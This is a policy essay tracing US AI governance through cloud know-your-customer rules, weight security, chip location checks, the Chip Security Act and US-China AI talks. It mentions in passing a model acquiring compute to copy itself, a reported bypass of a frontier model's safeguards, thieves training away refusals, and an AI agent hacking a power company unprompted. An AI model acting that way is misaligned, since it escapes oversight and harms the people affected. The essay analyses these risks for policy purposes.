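Officials who test a finished model learn what it can do, but not who is training the next one. Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud company may be the first outsider to know about a very large training run. It can also see when a Chinese company rents chips that the Chinese company is not allowed to buy, and officials in Washington have shown much more interest in these rentals than in large training runs.

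### Checking who rents the chips

Banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious ones to the government, which is known as "know your customer". Janet Egan, then at Harvard, and Heim, then at GovAI, proposed the same duty for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Microsoft had already called for something similar, and Anderljung and Carlier had listed rules at cloud companies as a research topic in 2021.

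The scheme relies on the way cloud companies charge for chips, which is by the hour. They can therefore add up a customer's compute without looking at its data. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so a customer would need at least

10²⁶ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 28 million chip-hours

to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit in Biden's 2023 order. Egan and Heim wanted to start lower, at about the compute used for GPT-4, which only a handful of models had then reached. A customer approaching the limit would have to name its directors and owners and say broadly what the computing was for. The cloud company would verify the answers and tell the government about customers who fitted a "high-risk" profile. Some of the suggested warning signs concerned foreign rivals, such as a place on the Entity List. Others could apply to anyone, such as money of unclear origin or a request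 for far more compute than the leading models normally use.

They wanted to close a gap in the chip controls, which let a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 legally rent one. They also wanted to let the government see risky training by any customer, American or foreign, and to give it a checkpoint for future safety rules. In a footnote, they considered a model that tries to acquire more computers to copy itself, and suggested that cloud companies make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

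Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, which a bill in Congress had proposed that July. A seller can't recall a chip after shipping it to China, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. Flynn had wanted to keep China dependent on American chips for much the same reason.

Biden signed his order in the month their paper appeared, so the published version is unlikely to have been his source, though Heim may have discussed the idea with officials earlier. Alstott had also told the Senate in September that owners of large clusters should check the identity of anyone doing a very large computation. The order, as published in the Federal Register, is narrower than either proposal. It told the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that might help with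 cyber attacks. Until the Secretary chose a definition, a model counted if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and was trained on a cluster above the order's size limit. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to check their foreign customers and pass on the same reports.

The restriction to foreigners comes from the emergency powers Biden used, which are meant for threats from abroad. In a letter to Congress published by the White House (2023), he said he was acting under a continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. American developers had to report on themselves, but he gave the government no second source of information about them. If one of them failed to report a run, its cloud company had no duty to report it.

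The identity check was also older than the AI proposals. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Hackers were renting American servers, using them for an attack and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Egan and Heim suggested building on this order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed on 29 January, combined Trump's identity checks with the reports on training that Biden had ordered. It would also have let the Commerce Secretary restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers from a country with many malicious users. A cloud company with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

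Evasion is a serious problem for such a scheme. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller amounts. A developer could likewise buy six million chip-hours from each of five cloud companies and stay far below the limit at all of them. Egan and Heim replied that developers prefer one large, closely connected cluster and that orders of this size usually go through a sales team. That was a good answer in 2023, but it will be less convincing if developers learn to train across scattered data centres. They also suggested that cloud companies compare customer lists using cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers they have in common, although competition law might hinder this.

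Limiting the check to foreigners makes evasion easier, because a foreign buyer can set up an American company. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal register of companies' real owners, due to start in January 2024, would help. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from that register, which made it much less useful for catching such buyers. Some commenters on Trump's order in 2021 also warned that skilled hackers would get past any identity check and that honest foreign customers would switch to other countries' cloud companies.

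BIS had still not finalised the rule in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect reports on training.

Cloud access came up again in 2026, this time as a question about China. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in June by congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further with an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to Morrison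 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia therefore has to check whether a customer belongs to a company in Beijing.

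| | Egan and Heim, October 2023 | Biden's order and proposed rule, 2023–2024 | BIS rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Dangerous frontier models; Chinese military use | Foreign hackers with powerful models | China getting round the chip controls |
| Customers checked | Anyone above the limit | Foreigners | Companies based in or owned from listed countries |
| Limit | About the compute of GPT-4 | 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster | "Significant" compute |
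| Result | Records, reports and possible refusal | Identity checks and reports | Licence for the chips |

Officials kept the idea of monitoring through cloud companies, but instead of looking for dangerous training whoever was doing it, they focused on foreigners. A GovAI researcher had suggested both the broader and the narrower aim to officials, and Trump's 2021 order already gave them a version that applied only to foreigners.

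### Protecting model weights from thieves

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without its developer's monitoring, and can usually train away its refusals. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined how to prevent such theft. They describe 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to bribing an employee, and estimate which of five classes of attacker could manage each one. The classes differ in the people, time and money available for a single operation.

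| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state, ordinary operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

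Each class has a matching security level. A developer at level 3 can probably stop most attacks by criminal syndicates, but not an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service. Nevo and colleagues concluded that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years of research and probably government help. Many of their near-term recommendations were simpler, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people access them and hiring outsiders to try to steal them.

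Size helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If the developer limits the outgoing connection from the machines that hold it to a million bits per second, a thief would need

(1.6 × 10¹³) ÷ 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about six months, to copy it over that connection. This does nothing about an employee who walks out with a disk, which is why the report also covers insiders and physical access.

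Such precautions slow down researchers, who work faster with the weights close at hand. *Security*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The five levels partly address this problem, because a company can save the most burdensome measures for its most dangerous models. It is harder to answer the objection that a rival may not need the weights, since a state that has the chips and learns how to train a better model can make its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the method to the techniques and know-how behind a model, and notes that someone can pass on some of these in a brief conversation.

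The route into policy starts at RAND, where Nevo and colleagues published an interim version of the report in 2023 with Alstott and Matheny as co-authors. That year, RAND staff also made recommendations for Biden's order, under which developers only had to describe their security. The final report acknowledges contributions from Heim and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. People around the Oxford programme were therefore involved, although security specialists did most of the work. The copy-proof chips in the 2018 *Malicious Use* appendix were a much narrower idea.

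Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 treated weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning things that would greatly lower the cost of obtaining a model's abilities if someone other than the developer had them. It made the threat of foreign spying on American AI companies a high intelligence priority and told agencies to share warnings with developers. The memorandum addressed the same danger as RAND's report and reflected the same belief that companies would need government help against the strongest attackers, but it did not require developers to reach any of the report's five security levels.

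Three months later, BIS took a different approach in the diffusion rule, which controlled the export of model weights for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, because a licence cannot protect something anyone can download. A company generally needed a licence to send controlled weights abroad, with an exception for companies from close allies. This could keep copies out of poorly guarded foreign data centres, but it would not stop a spy from stealing weights from an American one.

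The weight controls never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the whole diffusion rule, according to Miller & Chevalier, a law firm. Days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request and concluded that it was itself a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. Pillsbury, another law firm, advised clients that the diffusion rule therefore remained legally in effect.

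### The order to Anthropic

A month after that decision, the Commerce Department did apply export controls to particular models. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that this included foreigners in the United States, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the letter.

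Another company had told the administration it could bypass the safeguards on Mythos. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, says the company was reportedly Amazon and that the White House was worried about China's access. An official told Axios that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release, and that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that the administration blamed the way Anthropic responded to the warning.

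Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that made the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had little besides the company's account to judge it by. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

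Officials restricted foreigners because export law allowed them to, much as Biden's emergency powers had led him to focus on foreign cloud customers. An order about customers does not stop anyone from stealing a model's weights, which customers never receive when they use the model over the internet. An American hacker could also have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

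Policymakers in Washington took up the concern about stolen weights almost unchanged, but they got it from RAND, not Oxford. They did not adopt RAND's main remedy, as no federal rule has required developers to meet a RAND security level. The export controls shifted the focus from poor security at home to foreign access. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift after 2023 from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to protecting AI from outside threats. Weight security fits the newer priority well, which may be why interest in it outlasted Biden's order.

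### Chips that limit their own use

If a chip could enforce a rule itself, governments would depend less on what its owner told them. In its October 2023 revision of the chip controls, BIS asked for ideas for such technical features, hoping they would let it exempt some chips. RAND researchers, including Heim, responded in January 2024 with *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024).

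They described two designs. Under "offline licensing", a chip carries a counter and a digital licence for a certain amount of computing. When the owner has used up that amount, the chip stops working properly until the regulator issues another licence. The "fixed set" design lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of chips chosen in advance. A buyer could use the group for ordinary work but could not connect thousands of chips to train a frontier model.

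The same month, the Center for a New American Security published *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), which had broader aims. The paper also proposed operating licences, but suggested that chips might one day help a developer prove what it had trained without revealing the model or the data. Such proof could support an agreement between rival countries, which Dafoe had considered difficult because cheating on AI is hard to detect. The paper argued that none of this required secret monitoring or "back doors".

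The record of limits on how chips are used is discouraging. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. The company accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by 2022 outsiders had defeated it on most of the others. A government trying to use smuggled AI chips would have far more skill and money than cryptocurrency miners.

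### Checking location by signal delay

A location check asks less of the chip. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so the chip is at most

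distance = 300 × *t* ÷ 2 = 150 × *t* kilometres away.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of the server, which rules out all of China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. Its owner could disguise its internet address, but sending the signal by a longer route would only add to the delay.

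The check is less useful near borders. A 5-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would also be possible from the Chinese city of Nanning, about 330 kilometres away. To rule that out, investigators would need servers closer to the data centre and quicker replies. A slow reply may only mean that the network is congested or the cable takes an indirect route, so the check can confirm that a chip is where it should be but cannot prove that it is in China.

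The result also depends on the key staying secret. If someone extracts it, a cheap computer in Singapore can respond in place of a chip that is in Shenzhen. A chip that its owner has disconnected will not respond at all, which is suspicious but can have an innocent explanation. The method also does not identify who is using the chip, so the chip still passes if a Beijing company rents it over the internet. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses this problem, which location checks cannot solve.

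### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make companies verify the location of exported AI chips. In July, the Trump administration's AI plan also recommended exploring location checks. Days later, China's internet regulator cited the American calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the administration had just agreed to let the company sell in China.

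A strong objection to the policy is that foreign customers may buy Chinese chips if they believe Washington can watch American ones or switch them off. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should never have them, since hackers might learn to use them too. Supporters can reply that a location check, in which a chip sends a signed answer to a random number, reveals where the chip is but nothing about the owner's work, and needs no kill switch. This is a good defence of location checks but not of operating licences, which are designed to stop a chip from working, and customers who distrust the American government may not care about the difference.

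In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether the checks would work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said the checks were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass and had nothing in writing to support his account. Nvidia did not comment.

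Lawmakers have since made the bill more flexible. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger without legal training, examines the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including signals from the chip and "periodic" inspections of the data centre. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, so inspections should be random. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the first requirement, longer than in the original version. If it chose inspections or company statements, the law might not add any new function to chips.

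In July members of Congress moved to add the bill and two other measures on chips to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for including a group of chip bills in the defence package (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Congress was still negotiating the final text.

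On-chip controls had not become a legal requirement by early December 2026. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues wanted chips that would protect models from copying, and a 2024 CNAS report expressed hope that chips might help rivals verify an agreement. The version closest to adoption, which Congress is considering, would instead help find chips that smugglers have taken to China.

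## From avoiding a race to keeping a lead

An AI developer that spends time on precautions may lose to one that does not. FHI researchers were working on that problem four years before Dafoe set up the Oxford programme, and he returned to it repeatedly in his 2018 agenda. The researchers generally wanted to make the race less intense. In September 2022 the White House announced that it wanted to stay as far ahead as possible. The two aims are partly compatible, because the FHI researchers' mathematics implies that a developer with a bigger lead can spend more time on precautions without being overtaken.

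### A model of rival teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind which team succeeds when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

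Suppose there are two teams with full enmity, and neither knows how skilled it or the other is. Skill can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Both teams start at a safety level of 0.80, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.80 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster, which takes away about 0.005. The gain is larger, so the cut is worth making. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until the two amounts are equal, at a safety level of 0.50.

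In general, with n teams and a maximum skill of µ, each team's safety level is

s = µ ÷ (e × n),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. In the example, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so the race is worth 0.25 to it. If both had stayed at full safety, it would have been worth 0.50 to each. They would both gain from an agreement, but each would then be tempted to break it.

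The result changes if the teams know one another's skill. Say the leader has a skill of 0.9 and its rival 0.6, a lead of 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. With full enmity the rival prefers a one-in-five chance of success to certain defeat, so it makes the cut. The leader is secure only when it lowers its safety to 0.3, because the rival could then take no precautions at all and still not pass it. For a lead of Δ, the leader's safety level is

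s = Δ ÷ e,

again up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the lead therefore makes the leader twice as safe, and so does halving the enmity.

Averaged over all the levels of skill that teams might have, with a maximum of 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
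| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity between them increase the danger, as most people would expect. The effect of information was more surprising to Armstrong and colleagues. Teams are safest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risks. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were close to this situation, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is less true now that anyone can compare the leading companies' released models.

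They advised groups to build trust, share discoveries, merge projects and agree on common aims. "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," they wrote. They did not recommend helping one team get far ahead, although the formula for known skill would support that too.

The model leaves out a good deal. In an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, one reader objected that caution may slow a team down less than the model assumes, because a team needs some safety for its AI to work at all. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator. That would matter because a regulator could make every team in its own country, though not teams abroad, stay at the safer level that none of them would choose alone.

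### Accidents, misuse and structure

In February 2019, a few weeks after CSET opened, Zwetsloot and Dafoe named the problem "structural risk" in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They wrote that most people sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that someone intends, such as an attack with a drone that finds its own target. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Structural risk, the category they added, arises when technology changes the situation people are in, or when that situation pushes people to use technology dangerously.

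"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" includes the example of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it easy to track submarines and mobile missiles, a government might fear losing its weapons and fire them early in a crisis, even though the AI had worked correctly and nobody had misused it. The article compares such a situation to an avalanche, where it is more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

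Their other main example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned emergency braking off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close the unit. The crash was therefore an accident with a structural cause, which shows that the three categories overlap. The categories are more useful for choosing a response than for classifying disasters, since better engineers would not have removed the pressure.

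The distinction matters for policy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if only one party changed its behaviour, so countries would have to act together. They would need a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, a way to monitor compliance and a credible way to punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe knew this would be hard, but pointed out that rivals had done it before, for example in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

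Zwetsloot held posts at both CSET and the Oxford programme when the article appeared. This is unusually clear evidence that one of the programme's central ideas was present at CSET from the start. It is harder to show whether the idea influenced the government.

### Cooperation with allies

A year later, CSET published *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk et al., 2020), a report on how the United States and its allies could cooperate to promote a "democratic way of AI". Its co-authors included Tarun Chhabra, who would soon run technology policy at the National Security Council. The main danger it described was that China, Russia and other authoritarian states would use AI for censorship and surveillance and export the technology to others.

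They knew about structural risk. They warned that leaders might put AI into early-warning and command systems as warfare sped up, and that competitors might deploy military AI without enough testing. They also thought markets would underinvest in safety. They thanked Zwetsloot, Matheny, Toner, Khan and Teddy Collins, among others, for comments.

Imbrie and colleagues nevertheless proposed ten initiatives for only one side of the contest, and China was not among the partners they recommended for any of them. Allies would develop common standards for testing AI, fund joint research on verifying that systems work, and coordinate export controls to keep China dependent on imported AI chips. In effect, they treated the allies as one team. In the 2013 model, having fewer teams usually reduces the danger, but uniting the allies would not reduce enmity towards China.

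CSET also studied cooperation with China. Two months earlier, Andrew Imbrie, the lead author of the alliances report, had written a CSET brief on AI safety and stability among great powers with Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military. They looked for practical ways to work with China and Russia. The subject had been among CSET's first projects. Future officials could therefore have drawn on CSET's work on either cooperation or competition, and their best-known policy, the October 2022 chip controls, drew on the work on competition.

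### Sullivan's doctrine

Three weeks before the government announced those controls, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan explained the thinking behind them at a conference on emerging technologies. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" in its export controls, aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

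Suppose a new generation of chips appears every two years. Under a sliding scale, Washington always lets China buy chips that are two generations behind the best, so the gap stays at two generations. If Washington instead keeps the limit where it is today, the gap grows to five generations after six years unless Chinese companies advance on their own.

Sullivan's reasons were power and prosperity. He said computing, biotechnology and clean energy would be the most important technologies of the next decade, and that advances in computing were driving military modernisation. He also said sanctions had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, and cited this as proof that export controls could wear down an enemy's forces. He did not mention AI accidents or using a lead to make AI safer.

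Sullivan thought competition was compatible with diplomacy. On The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, he later described the administration's approach as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition" so that it did not become a conflict. He thought this approach could work even with very powerful AI, given enough diplomacy. Dafoe would probably have agreed about the diplomacy, but he had treated the competition itself as a source of the danger.

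### The case that a lead makes AI safer

The safety argument for a lead is that a developer a year ahead can spend nine months on testing and still finish first, whereas one a month ahead cannot. Dafoe made a conditional version of this argument in 2018. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) argued that the United States and its democratic allies could lead in AI and use that position to advance global security. His model was Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States, then the leading nuclear power, offered to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology and reduce its dangers.

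This argument holds only if the lead is over the closest competitor. In the 2013 model, a leader's caution depends on the team just behind it, and an American company's closest competitor is often another American company. Suppose two American companies have skills of 0.9 and 0.8, and a Chinese company has 0.6. With full enmity among all three, the leader's safety level is only 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 even if export controls lower the Chinese company's skill to 0.3.

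The outcome is safer if the American companies dislike each other less than they fear China. Armstrong and colleagues suggested this refinement but did not work it out. Suppose enmity between the American companies is 0.2. The second company would then tolerate a safety level of up to 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 from the leader without trying to overtake it. The Chinese company, with full enmity, tolerates only 0.3, so it sets the limit on the leader's safety. Controls that push the Chinese company back raise that limit to 0.5, after which any further lead over China makes no difference. Whether the controls make American companies more careful therefore depends partly on how those companies behave towards one another, which the controls do not affect.

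The leader must also use its lead to improve safety. In the model it always does, because it wants its AI to work and gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. A real company can use that time to build more powerful AI or win customers. Buchanan has said that the time gained through the chip controls is worth nothing if nobody uses it.

The government has made some use of the time that a lead provides, through the 30-day head start in Trump's voluntary scheme of June 2026. The head start helps defenders only if attackers cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere, so in this case a lead over foreign developers does improve safety. But no federal law has required a leading company to use part of its lead to take precautions.

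A more basic difficulty is that slowing down for safety uses up the lead. A company that is a year ahead and tests for nine months has a three-month lead left. Someone who wants a lead for the sake of safety wants it to allow that testing, but an official who wants the largest possible lead will regard the nine months as a loss. Sullivan's stated goal includes no point at which the country would be far enough ahead to slow down.

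### The case that it feeds the race

Critics of the policy worry that trying to hold back a rival country also makes it more hostile and determined. Leung and colleagues had warned of this in 2019.

Under the formula for known skill, a larger lead can make the leader less careful if enmity rises enough. Suppose controls widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.9. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.40 to 0.33. If enmity was already close to 1, it has little room to rise, and almost any increase in the lead makes the leader more careful. Much of the disagreement depends on how bad relations already were in 2022. Someone who thinks China and the United States were already in a contest can think the controls did almost no diplomatic harm. Dafoe had described relations between China and the West as fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races, which suggests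 he thought in 2018 that they could still get much worse.

China appears to have responded to the controls by investing in substitutes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy with a licence, while they tried to build their own supply. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he thought they were "probably many years behind". Bessent had an interest in defending the policy, and the low orders could have other explanations. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the hope of Flynn and others at CSET that China would remain dependent on American suppliers.

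China might have raced just as hard without the controls. Its government announced in 2017, five years before the chip rule, that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. American companies were also racing each other for reasons unrelated to China. The controls probably changed how China competes, by pushing it to develop its own chips, more than whether it competes. If so, both sides overstate their case, because the controls did not start the race and there is little sign that they have made the leading American developers more cautious.

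### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments continued to discuss AI while they competed. On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, at a summit in Britain. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or accidental. That wording covers misuse and accidents, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had considered an incomplete list of AI risks. The declaration set no limits on AI development, but it showed that both governments would endorse a statement about frontier risk.

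Later that month Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chhabra, one of the main architects of the chip controls, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Critics of the controls can cite that complaint as evidence that the controls hindered cooperation, though the Chinese did attend, a year and a half after the controls began. The governments held no second round before Biden left office.

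In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement came closest to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind, since it concerned a danger that either country could create by trying to react faster than the other. Each side gave up very little, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The two leaders set up no way to check whether either country was keeping its word.

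Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025, but their governments do not seem to have held another dedicated dialogue on AI until September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called it the countries' first, overlooking Geneva, and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails. At a summit in Washington the same week, Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account that Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. Misuse is probably the easiest of the three dangers for rivals to tackle together, because they can target criminals and terrorists without limiting themselves.

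The summit's main result on AI was a channel for handling incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that both governments confirmed the channel, planned an AI dialogue for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level arrangements as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) were more reserved, saying that the countries shared a risk but that competition loomed. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

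Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding. If an AI agent on an American server broke into a Chinese power company without anyone's instruction, officials in Washington could tell Beijing that the break-in was not an attack. They would not have to reveal how capable the agent was, so the channel largely avoids the problem with information that Armstrong and colleagues had identified. But it is weaker than even the mildest international body in Dafoe's agenda.

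Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi's wish to keep the technology under human control. The next day Bessent said they had reached a more specific agreement on military AI. He described it in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

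The difference matters because most military decisions are small. If a general ordered a battle and a drone then chose its own target, that would break the first version but perhaps not the second. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi had used about nuclear weapons. A person who approves a computer's recommendation within seconds is involved, but may not be in control. But the new understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work. By the standards Zwetsloot and Dafoe set in 2019, the two countries had gone some way towards a shared definition of one problem, but had not agreed on exactly what to prohibit, how to monitor compliance or what would happen to a country that broke the rules.

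Bessent saw no conflict between this agreement and the competition. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.
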